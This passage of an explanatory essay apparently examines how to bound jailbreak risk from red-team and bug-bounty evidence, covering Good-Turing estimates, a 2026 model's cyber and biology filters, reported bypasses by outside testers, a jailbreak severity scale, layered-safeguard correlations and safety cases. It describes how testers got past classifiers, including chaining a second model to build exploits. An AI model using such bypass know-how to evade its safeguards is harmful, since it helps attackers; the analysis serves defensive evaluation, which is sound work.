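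Anthropic continued with invitation-only bounties, including one on Claude Opus 4, announced in May 2025 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and another on Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The newest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested went through 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. This bound is weaker than the prototype's only because the test was shorter.

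### Unequal skill, shared ideas and learning

The bound applies to "comparable effort", but an hour of one person's effort may be far more likely to find a flaw than an hour of another's. Suppose newcomers with almost no chance of success spent 950 of the 1,000 hours, and experts spent the other 50. The bound for experts is then one find per 17 hours. At that rate, an expert would have a 91% chance of success in a 40-hour week.

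Expert results suggest that tester skill matters in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. According to Computer Weekly, the time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives a range of about 30 minutes to five hours across providers. These were not the systems in Anthropic's bounties, so these figures can't be used to convert expert hours into bounty hours, but several expert hours is still far less than several thousand bounty hours. AISI also measured a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, so a bound for one model should not be carried over to the next.

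Red teamers also share ideas. If 20 people each work for 50 hours but all try the same techniques from the same public forums, each person after the first adds little. In the extreme case, the 1,000 hours amount to a single 50-hour attempt. One failed attempt is compatible with a success rate as high as 95% for attempts of that kind.

The assumption that testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate fails because people learn. Cunningham and colleagues report that universal jailbreaks against one older system took 27 hours each on average, and the only one found against another took 100 hours. If 1,000 people had spent one hour each on these systems, they would probably have found nothing. Participants in the 2025 bounty averaged about 26 hours, so many may have stopped too early. A developer should therefore report how long individuals worked as well as the total hours.

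The public demonstration shows how assuming a constant rate can mislead. Nobody had passed all eight levels by the end of the fifth day, when participants had spent about 2,640 hours if they worked at an even pace. The upper bound at that point was one pass per 880 hours, or an average of 1.2 passes over the last two days. There were four, which would happen about 3% of the time at that rate. Late successes were to be expected because participants had to work through the levels and Anthropic didn't announce the prizes until the third day.

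### What a failed campaign is worth

One way to avoid these problems is to count a campaign, meaning one complete and independent attempt to get past the filter, as a single trial. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred requests, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a different person or team and no shared information. Kaur says that if evaluators misuse the method in their own favor, they will most likely do it by counting each request as a trial.

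If 20 independent campaigns of 50 hours each find nothing, the upper bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 14%. This bound holds even if the rate of discovery changes during the 50 hours, but it does not apply to an attacker who spends 200 hours.

How far a failed campaign should move belief depends on two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

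Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

As with benchmarks, the posterior odds that the system is unsafe are the prior odds times this ratio. The table shows the result when the prior odds are even.

| q₁ (unsafe system) | q₀ (safe system) | Failed campaigns | Likelihood ratio | Chance the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 | 12% |
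| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.36 | 27% |

Kaur's main comparison is between two kinds of red-team campaign. Both have a 0.9 chance of succeeding if the filter doesn't work (q₁), but the first has a 0.1 chance of succeeding if it does (q₀), and the second has a 0.85 chance. One failed campaign of the first kind provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the filter works, more than the 2.92 bits from five failed campaigns of the second. A benchmark distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence as that single campaign. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, a failed campaign provides no evidence about the filter, so a red team's high success rate on other systems is not enough to make its failure informative.

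A campaign could appear to succeed against a safe system if the grading is too lenient. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in their bounty mostly exploited the grading with long or vaguely relevant answers, which scored well but would have been much less useful than an unprotected model's. Such reports raise q₀. Measuring q₀ is hard because the tester needs a system that is known to be safe, but Kaur notes that an upper bound on q₀ is enough for a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

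To measure q₁, the developer needs a positive control, a system known to be faulty, such as an old version of the filter with known gaps or one of the mutants described earlier. The red team should not know which system it is attacking, and the control's gaps should be about as hard to find as the ones the developer worries about. A few campaigns give only a rough estimate of q₁. If five out of five succeed against the control, q₁ could be as low as 55%, and a single campaign that found nothing in the real filter would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.45 at best.

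Few developers publish such a measurement, but Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in much the same way, so the older ones can serve as controls.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk finds | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
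| Two-stage filter with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Queries can replace hours here as a rough measure of effort. At the rate for the oldest system, in the top row, 198,000 queries would produce no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. Someone who started at even odds should therefore still see a 24% chance that the newest system is as weak as the oldest, even assuming that a good system would never yield a universal jailbreak. The 24% may be slightly too high, because Anthropic improved the bounty's terms over time and later participants may have got more out of each query.

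The high-risk finds are also inconclusive. The newest system had the fewest per query, but if it were exactly as weak as the oldest, a split at least this favorable to it would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

The two-stage filter without the probe had a more convincing result. A system as weak as the oldest one would have survived 569,000 queries only about 4% of the time. But experts outside the bounty did defeat the two-stage filter, so the bounty was good evidence only about the people who took part in it.

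*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a technique that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The attacks found one for under $300 on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of up to $14,000. The failure on the last two models is informative because the same tools broke the other two. But the tools combined known techniques, and FAR.AI held some back. FAR.AI also reports that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold on some models, and it says that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

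### Estimating what nobody has found yet

When a red team does find gaps, the pattern of its reports helps to show how much it has overlooked. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next report is of a new kind ≈ kinds reported exactly once / all reports

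If a red team files 60 reports, and 12 of them are each the only one of its kind, the next report has about a 20% chance of being of a new kind. This is because the reports could have arrived in any order, so any of the 60 could have come last, and in 12 of those 60 cases the last report would have been of a new kind.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. In one example, a tool tested image-reading software for 12 hours with 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the program had been taken by only one input each. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives about a 7 in a million chance that the next input takes a new path. After 24 hours, with 95 such paths and 124.8 million inputs, the chance was about 8 in 10 million. The tool had found no crashes, but any new kind of crash would have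 counted as a new path, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals one. A red team that has found no universal jailbreak could make the same estimate from its partial successes, if it sorts them so that a universal jailbreak would count as a new kind.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to reports from people who try software before its release. They call it an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but any single estimate can easily be too low. In their simulation of 25 reports on a program with 20 equally common defects, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of the runs.

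The estimate depends on who sends the reports. Reports from ordinary users help predict what the next user will encounter, while reports from red teamers help predict what a similar red teamer will find. The estimate is useless for a list with one entry per defect, because every kind then appears exactly once and the formula gives 100%. A bounty that pays only the first person to report each gap tends to produce such a list, because nobody else has a reason to report it. Developers who want to use the estimate should reward duplicate reports, or at least record them.

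Adaptive search causes a more serious problem. Many fuzzing tools keep the inputs that reached new parts of a program and build on them, so the chance of finding a particular fault rises during the search. Böhme's 2018 study found that the estimates held up reasonably well for such a tool, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk. An engineer who stops once the estimate looks low enough might have to search for orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk that low.

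Red teamers build on their partial successes too, so the true chance in the example of 60 reports could be well above 20%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also limits the estimate to attackers whose resources are similar to the tester's or smaller, and whose tools are no more efficient.

### The debate over red teaming

Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that no amount of random testing without a failure justifies any confidence that a program has no faults. He replies that testing can still put an upper limit on the probability that the next input will reveal one. These positions are compatible, and the attacker claim needs only a similar limit on how easily people like the testers can find a gap.

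The main argument for red teaming is that defenses with good scores on fixed sets of attacks have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular red teaming by people because developers who rely on synthetic tests can end up fitting the filter to a limited set of cases. HackerOne, which ran the bounties, argues in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that outsiders find flaws that a system's builders miss. The company sells such testing, but the public demonstration supports its point.

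Critics object to how developers count and present the results. Kaur cites Chouldechova and colleagues, who concluded that attack success rates rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison between systems. The programmer Willison was disappointed that the 2025 bounty set a single universal jailbreak as its goal, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports described techniques that got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, though none got more than five answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

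Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because they were mainly worried about non-experts, who would need reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a good answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. thezvi's point about a person stuck on one step also applies here.

Requiring answers to every question also means that one unusually difficult question can prevent any technique from counting as universal, even if the filter handles the others badly. In the bounty, participants answered the easiest question in over 30 reports and the hardest in only four. Developers should therefore publish results for each question, as Sharma and colleagues did.

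People also disagree about whether a bounty makes attacks easier or harder than in real life. In the public demonstration, an automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed the gaps. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants represented only some possible attackers, and that bigger rewards might have led to stronger attacks.

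Whether an attack counts as a success can also depend on which part of the system the claim is about. One report in the 2025 bounty at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then found that a software error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens, or short pieces of text, after the classifier had flagged an answer. The company did not count the report, because the classifier had worked. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about the classifier, but an attacker would still have received the answers.

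## The evidence behind Claude Fable 5's filters in 2026

Anthropic relied on several of these kinds of evidence when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations can use, but it has extra filters for areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When a filter triggers, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 without safeguards wrote a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The harm claim for Fable 5 therefore depends on how reliably the filters switch attackers to Opus 4.8.

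### The release on June 9

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. An unnamed partner had found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The announcement also disclosed that the UK's AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. The system card has more detail on the tests of the cyber filters:

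| Test | System tested | Trials | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, 2 breaks of single tasks | None |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No breaks | None |
| Partner's test with 30 techniques | Fable 5 | Not stated | 0% compliance | Other models did worse |
| Automated red team | Fable 5 | Percentages only | 5% of tasks completed | Opus 4.7 73%, Opus 4.8 57% |
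| Exploit benchmark, no attempt to evade | Fable 5 | 410 episodes | 3 episodes not flagged | None |

Participants in the public bounty spent the 1,000 hours attacking a different model. Its filters used the same classifier as Fable 5's and a probe trained on the same data. If a private submission took as long as a public attempt, the bounty on Fable 5 amounts to about 20 hours of testing. With no universal jailbreak found, the upper bound on the rate is one per 7 hours of comparable effort, compared with one per 330 hours for the public bounty. How much of the stronger bound applies to Fable 5 depends on how similar the two filter systems are, and Anthropic says only that they are similar, not identical.

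Participants also worked under restrictions that a real attacker might not face. They had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so a failed attempt would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. This doesn't show that the participants would have found a gap if there was one. The automated red team provides better evidence of that, because the same attacker completed most of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with their default safeguards. The drop to 5% is large, but the precision of that figure depends on the number of tasks. One success in 20 tasks gives an upper bound of 22%, while five in 100 give 10%.

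The exploit benchmark supports a general claim about how often the filters miss undisguised attempts to build exploits. Three unflagged episodes in 410 give an upper bound of about 1.9% on the miss rate if the episodes are independent. They probably aren't, because they consist of ten attempts at each of 41 flaws. The filters took 27 turns on average to flag an episode, so a good deal of work could have been done before the flag.

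### Two tests of the same filter

AISI and the unnamed partner both tested the launch version of the cyber filters, with very different results. Within a few hours, AISI's red team had a jailbreak that got answers to single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a longer automated attack, though not reliably for a complete one. AISI called these results interim and warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

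The partner's 0% therefore covers only 30 public techniques, which any developer can collect and train a filter to block. It does little to support the attacker claim, since people with a new technique got through on the same kind of request. It also doesn't give a usable bound on the population claim, because the card doesn't state the number of requests. The bound would be 3% with 100 independent requests and 0.3% with 1,000.

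Other outside testers had mixed success. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, jailbroke Opus 4.8 with Fable's filters and used it to exploit a Firefox flaw. It had developed the jailbreak on an earlier version of the filters and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on one ransomware task without success. A third company, ALICE, found that the filters blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not get the model to complete any of the set tasks.

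Anthropic wrote in the card that it expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. This is the most useful statement of the attacker claim in the June documents because it specifies the attackers and their effort. It claims much less than a reader might infer from 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. AISI's results are roughly consistent with this expectation for long automated attacks but not for single requests.

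### Fallbacks and false alarms

The launch announcement also put fallbacks at under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. The fallback rate depends heavily on what users are doing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an account of outside attempts to evaluate the model, reports a rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. None of these figures measures how often the filters miss harmful requests.

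The system card also reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects when used without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model. This figure is not the filters' false-alarm rate, because a user whose harmless request goes to Opus 4.8 will usually still get an answer.

### Withdrawal and return

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By Anthropic's account, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

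The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the announcement doesn't give the number of cases. One miss in 101 trials and nine misses in 1,000 would both justify the statement, but the upper bound on the miss rate would be 4.6% in the first case and 1.6% in the second.

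Even with many trials, this would be a population claim about one technique that the developers had just trained the classifier to recognize. It shows that the repair worked, but not that the classifier will block the next technique. The retrained classifier is also a new version, so the bounty hours from before June 9 don't automatically count as evidence for it. Anthropic acknowledged that the new version flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so some of the improvement may have come from stricter blocking.

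Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Outside testing by a government body deserves some weight, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and Anthropic didn't say in the announcement how long the researchers tried, what they attempted or how often they succeeded. Because CAISI praised both versions, readers can't tell from its opinion how much the retraining helped.

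### A failed filter or a breach of the safety margin

Anthropic and its critics could agree on the facts about the Amazon report and still disagree on whether the filter had failed. Anthropic's classifiers block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and this margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak may therefore get past the classifier but reach only material in the margin. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as opposed to a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, or a universal one. It classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

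The best evidence for this reading is a comparison with other models. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these findings are right, the documented outputs gave an attacker almost nothing new, and the bypass hardly affects the harm claim.

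On the other reading, the filter should have blocked these requests, and outsiders got past it within three days of the launch. Anthropic's description of the filters, published after the model's return, gives this reading some support. It lists exploit development among the activities Anthropic intends to block, and the Amazon technique had produced an exploit demonstration.

The comparison with weaker models also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A technique that works on easy targets may work on hard ones too. Anthropic could test this by applying the technique to vulnerabilities that only Mythos-class models can find and publishing the number of attempts and successes. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to such models, but the announcement gives no counts from such a test.

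Neither reading contradicts the launch claim about universal jailbreaks, because nobody showed that the Amazon technique worked across most cyber tasks. Anthropic makes a strong case about the harm done by the reported outputs, but a weaker one about what a determined attacker could have achieved with the technique. Soon after launch, SecurityWeek reported on a separate jailbreak claim, which Anthropic disputed. Such disputes are hard to settle unless the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a success.

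### The proposed severity scale

Anthropic's July proposal tries to supply that agreement for cybersecurity. It first sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
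| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis | Allow |

Under this scheme, a request that gets through is a serious miss only if it belongs to one of the top two categories. A tester who counts every bypass will therefore report a higher miss rate than one who follows the table.

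The second part of the proposal, which Anthropic is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rates a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating adds up scores on four questions:

- *Capability gain*: how far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
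- *Breadth*: on how many different targets and tasks does it work?
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- *Discoverability*: how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

Reviewers may raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it, which limits a company's ability to play down an awkward finding. However, a score of zero for capability gain ends the process at CJS-0, whatever the other scores, so the choice of comparison tools is very important. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique would presumably score at or near zero.

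Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then would have been serious, because the example assumes that no other tool could. The same output today would rate CJS-0, since every scanner detects the flaw. A filter's severity record could therefore improve just because other models catch up. This makes sense for the harm claim, but readers can't use severity ratings from different dates to judge whether the filter itself got better.

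A technique that takes months of specialist work gets a discoverability score of zero. That is reasonable if the worry is that thousands of people will copy it, but less reasonable if the worry is a well-funded group that has already done the work. Such a group could have a universal jailbreak that is rated below the critical level.

### Fewer biology fallbacks in August

At launch, the biology filter blocked almost all biology questions, the opposite trade-off from the cyber filter's retraining. A filter that strict will miss few harmful requests even if it can't distinguish them from harmless ones. On August 7, Anthropic announced a revision that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

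Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmless and dangerous biology, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. It said it had verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. Its announcement did not include a miss rate for either version, so "generally" could mean 90% of the time or 99.9%.

The 85% reduction in diverted requests doesn't show whether the new filter misses more harmful ones. Suppose the old filter diverted 100,000 biology requests a month, 100 of them harmful, and the new one diverts 15,000. The reduction is 85% whether the new filter catches all 100 harmful requests or only 15.

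A spot check of the newly allowed requests would not help much either, because harmful ones are so rare. Even if reviewers read 2,995 of the 85,000 and found nothing harmful, the new filter could be missing 85 of the 100 harmful requests.

A direct comparison takes far less work. The developer can test the new filter on 299 varied harmful requests that the old one caught. If it catches them all, it misses fewer than 1% of such requests.

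The scope of the revision suggests that misses on ordinary harmful requests did not rise much. It mainly let through everyday questions about health, lab results and schoolwork, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. The effect on skilled attackers is harder to predict. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and a filter that allows more biology gives them more kinds of harmless request to imitate.

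### Fable 5.1 and the reclassified breaks

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 and a revised cyber filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model reports more about the filter than the June card did. On a test of harmful cyber requests, the classifiers "fully saturate" the evaluation, meaning they caught essentially everything. If they missed nothing, no category had a miss, which is relevant to the category claim. But the card's text doesn't give the number of requests per category, and catching all 30 requests in a category would still allow a miss rate of up to 9.5%.

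Another test used real traffic in which people looked for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's monitoring probes selected the traffic, and a language model graded it. The test set therefore leaves out harmful requests that the probes missed. The filter's first stage is also a probe, so if it misses similar requests, the test will overstate how much the filter catches.

The policy had also changed. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks such searches in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need them. An output that counted as a bypass in June could therefore be permitted in September. Some of the reduction in false alarms came from this policy change, so comparing the two filters' error rates would require applying the same policy to both.

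Trajectory Labs then spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak, but it reported 11 candidate breaks of individual tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and counted none of the 11 as a break. One was a permitted request to find and fix a flaw. In the other ten, Fable 5.1 had answered only requests that the policy allowed. Six of those ten sessions led to no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

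The choice of what to count changes the result considerably. The table gives the upper bound on the rate of task-specific breaks, assuming a constant rate:

| What counts as a break | Breaks in 74 hours | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's final classification | 0 | One per 25 hours |
| Any working exploit, even with a second model's help | 4 | One per 8 hours |
| All candidates reported by the testers | 11 | One per 4 hours |

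Anthropic's classification is defensible if the claim is about the classifier, which blocked requests that revealed the overall goal. But an attacker can use a second model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to the four exploits. Anthropic could test this prediction by giving the same tasks to the weaker model alone.

Gray Swan's test of the same filters is easier to interpret because the card gives the numbers. An automated attacker tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It succeeded on none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. If the questions are independent and representative, the upper bounds on this attacker's success rate are 3% for harmful questions and about 6% for dual-use ones.

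Anthropic concludes from all the tests that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is weaker than the June claim about universal jailbreaks, because a critical jailbreak must also be easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack, and highly useful to attackers.

Exact counts of this kind were rare in the developers' documents that Kaur reviewed. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June card with cards from OpenAI and Google, but it assesses how transparent the documents are, not how strong the safeguards are. FAR.AI's leaderboard compares safeguards, but it can't show whether Fable 5's are stronger than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because its attacks failed on both.

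### The November pause

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic again said, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allowed it to offer the model to everyone. Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

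The pause is consistent with the earlier claims. A miss does more damage when the model behind the filter is more capable, so filters that are good enough for Fable 5.2 may not be good enough for its successor. Anthropic will need a way to tell when the filters have improved enough, but the recall test in the September card can't show this because Fable 5.1's classifiers had already reached the top score.

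## Combining the evidence into a release decision

To end its pause, Anthropic will have to decide when its filters are good enough, and no single kind of test is sufficient for that. The decision covers a whole system, including a model trained to refuse, one or more filters, account bans, and staff who respond when something gets through. The evidence about these parts comes as miss rates, hours of red teaming and expert opinion, and someone has to combine it into a single yes-or-no decision.

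### Why miss rates don't multiply

The usual remedy for an imperfect filter is to add another safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, calls layered defense a core principle of risk management, but adds that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

Two filters that each miss 5% of harmful requests would jointly miss 0.25% if their misses were unrelated. In general,

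joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With ρ = 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 1.7%, nearly seven times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. The second filter catches only two-thirds of the harmful requests the first one missed, compared with 95% of harmful requests overall.

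The misses of two filters with nothing in common can easily have a correlation of 0.3. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy and each filter misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each filter misses 41%. Each filter then misses 5% overall. Even if their misses are unrelated within each group, both filters miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² of harmful requests, which is again 1.7%, the same rate that a correlation of 0.3 gives.

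The error from multiplying miss rates gets worse as filters improve. When both miss rates are small and equal, the joint miss rate is roughly the correlation ρ times the miss rate of one filter. Two filters that each miss 0.1% of requests, with a correlation of 0.1, jointly miss about one request in 10,000, while multiplying their miss rates gives one in a million.

A tester can run both filters on the same harmful requests and count how many get past both, without estimating ρ separately. But the count depends heavily on which requests are used and whether an attacker chose them.

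### Seven safeguards on one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three quantities that people tend to confuse:

- *Shared weak spots*: if an attacker works on each safeguard separately, do the same harmful goals succeed against both?
- *Shared misses*: if both safeguards read the same prompt, how often do both let it through? The formula above describes this quantity.
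- *The assembled system*: how often does an attacker succeed against all the safeguards together? This is what a developer actually faces.

None of these can replace another. Two filters might both fail on the same harmful goal, but each only on prompts that the other would have caught.

Researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and ran an automated attack with 100 harmful requests. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. A guard model alone cut this to 3%, and another safeguard cut it to 65%. The other five made no measurable difference.

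Because the guard model provided nearly all the protection, the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without it. The attack succeeded 57% of the time against the six together, compared with 65% against the strongest of them alone. Counting only the requests that got past every safeguard separately would have predicted 47%. Multiplying the six success rates would have predicted 14%, partly because that counts the model's own refusals six times. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

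Pairs of safeguards without the guard model tended to fail on the same requests, largely because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. The correlations between their failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Controlling for how easily each request gets answered removed 71% of the association. Without the comparison to an unprotected model, the correlations would have seemed to show that the safeguards share blind spots.

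The same control mattered for shared misses. Two safeguards had a perfect correlation on 800 shared prompts because neither had blocked any of them.

Layering safeguards also added false alarms. When the researchers ran the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts, 60 drew at least one refusal. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that had drawn no refusals in the separate runs. Some safeguards change what the model reads or writes, so together they can cause refusals that none causes alone.

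These figures don't apply to current products. The two target models, Vicuna and Llama 2, are small and old, and the attack succeeded too rarely on Llama 2 for most of the comparisons. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got past Vicuna's guard model 19% of the time instead of 3%, so even the strongest safeguard's result depended on which attack was used. The need to attack the assembled system still applies, because estimates based on its parts were too optimistic wherever the data could show a difference.

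In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and Zhang (2026) found that, for several groups of target models, panels of different small judge models controlled false alarms better than panels of identical ones. They recommend such panels for sorting requests by risk, not as a complete safeguard.

Evaluators who test the whole system can still credit the wrong layer for its protection. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of biology assistants, added two controls to models that already had their provider's safeguards. Both combinations passed the study's test for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. But the provider's blocking accounted for 55.3 points of that result, and the added controls for −4.3 and 0. If a company relied on this result and moved its added control to another provider's model, it might have no protection.

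### An argument that joins unlike evidence

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its writer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until reviewers can check each against evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and applies it to AI misuse.

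Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for a hypothetical developer. The authors come from AISI, the research group Redwood Research and two other institutions. Their main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold T of expected large-scale harm. The developer supports it in five steps:

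1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a particular route to harm.
2. Red teamers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many each person gets answered over time.
3. A separate exercise estimates how much time account bans would cost an attacker, and the developer adds this.
4. The developer enters the total delay into an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds in a year.
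5. The developer compares the estimate with T.

The uplift model assumes that safeguards work by using up an attacker's time. Let Q be the number of requests a person would make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) the extra days needed to get r requests past the safeguards. If p is the chance of causing the harm after a given number of days, then

p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r/Q days

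Someone who works for 100 days and loses 70 of them to the safeguards therefore has the same chance of success as someone who works for 30 days with an unprotected model.

In an invented example, 20 people a year attempt an attack. Half give up after 30 days and half after 100, and the safeguards take up 70% of each attacker's time.

| | Chance of success, 30 days | Chance of success, 100 days | Expected attacks per year |
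|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.5% | 2% | 0.25 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 0.5% | 0.05 |

The assistant adds 0.24 attacks per year without safeguards and 0.04 with them. If T is 0.05, the developer can release it with safeguards. But if 40 people a year attempt an attack instead of 20, the assistant adds 0.08 attacks even with safeguards, which is above T, although the red team's results are the same.

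Nobody can measure the number of attempts in advance, and several other inputs are also matters of judgment:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
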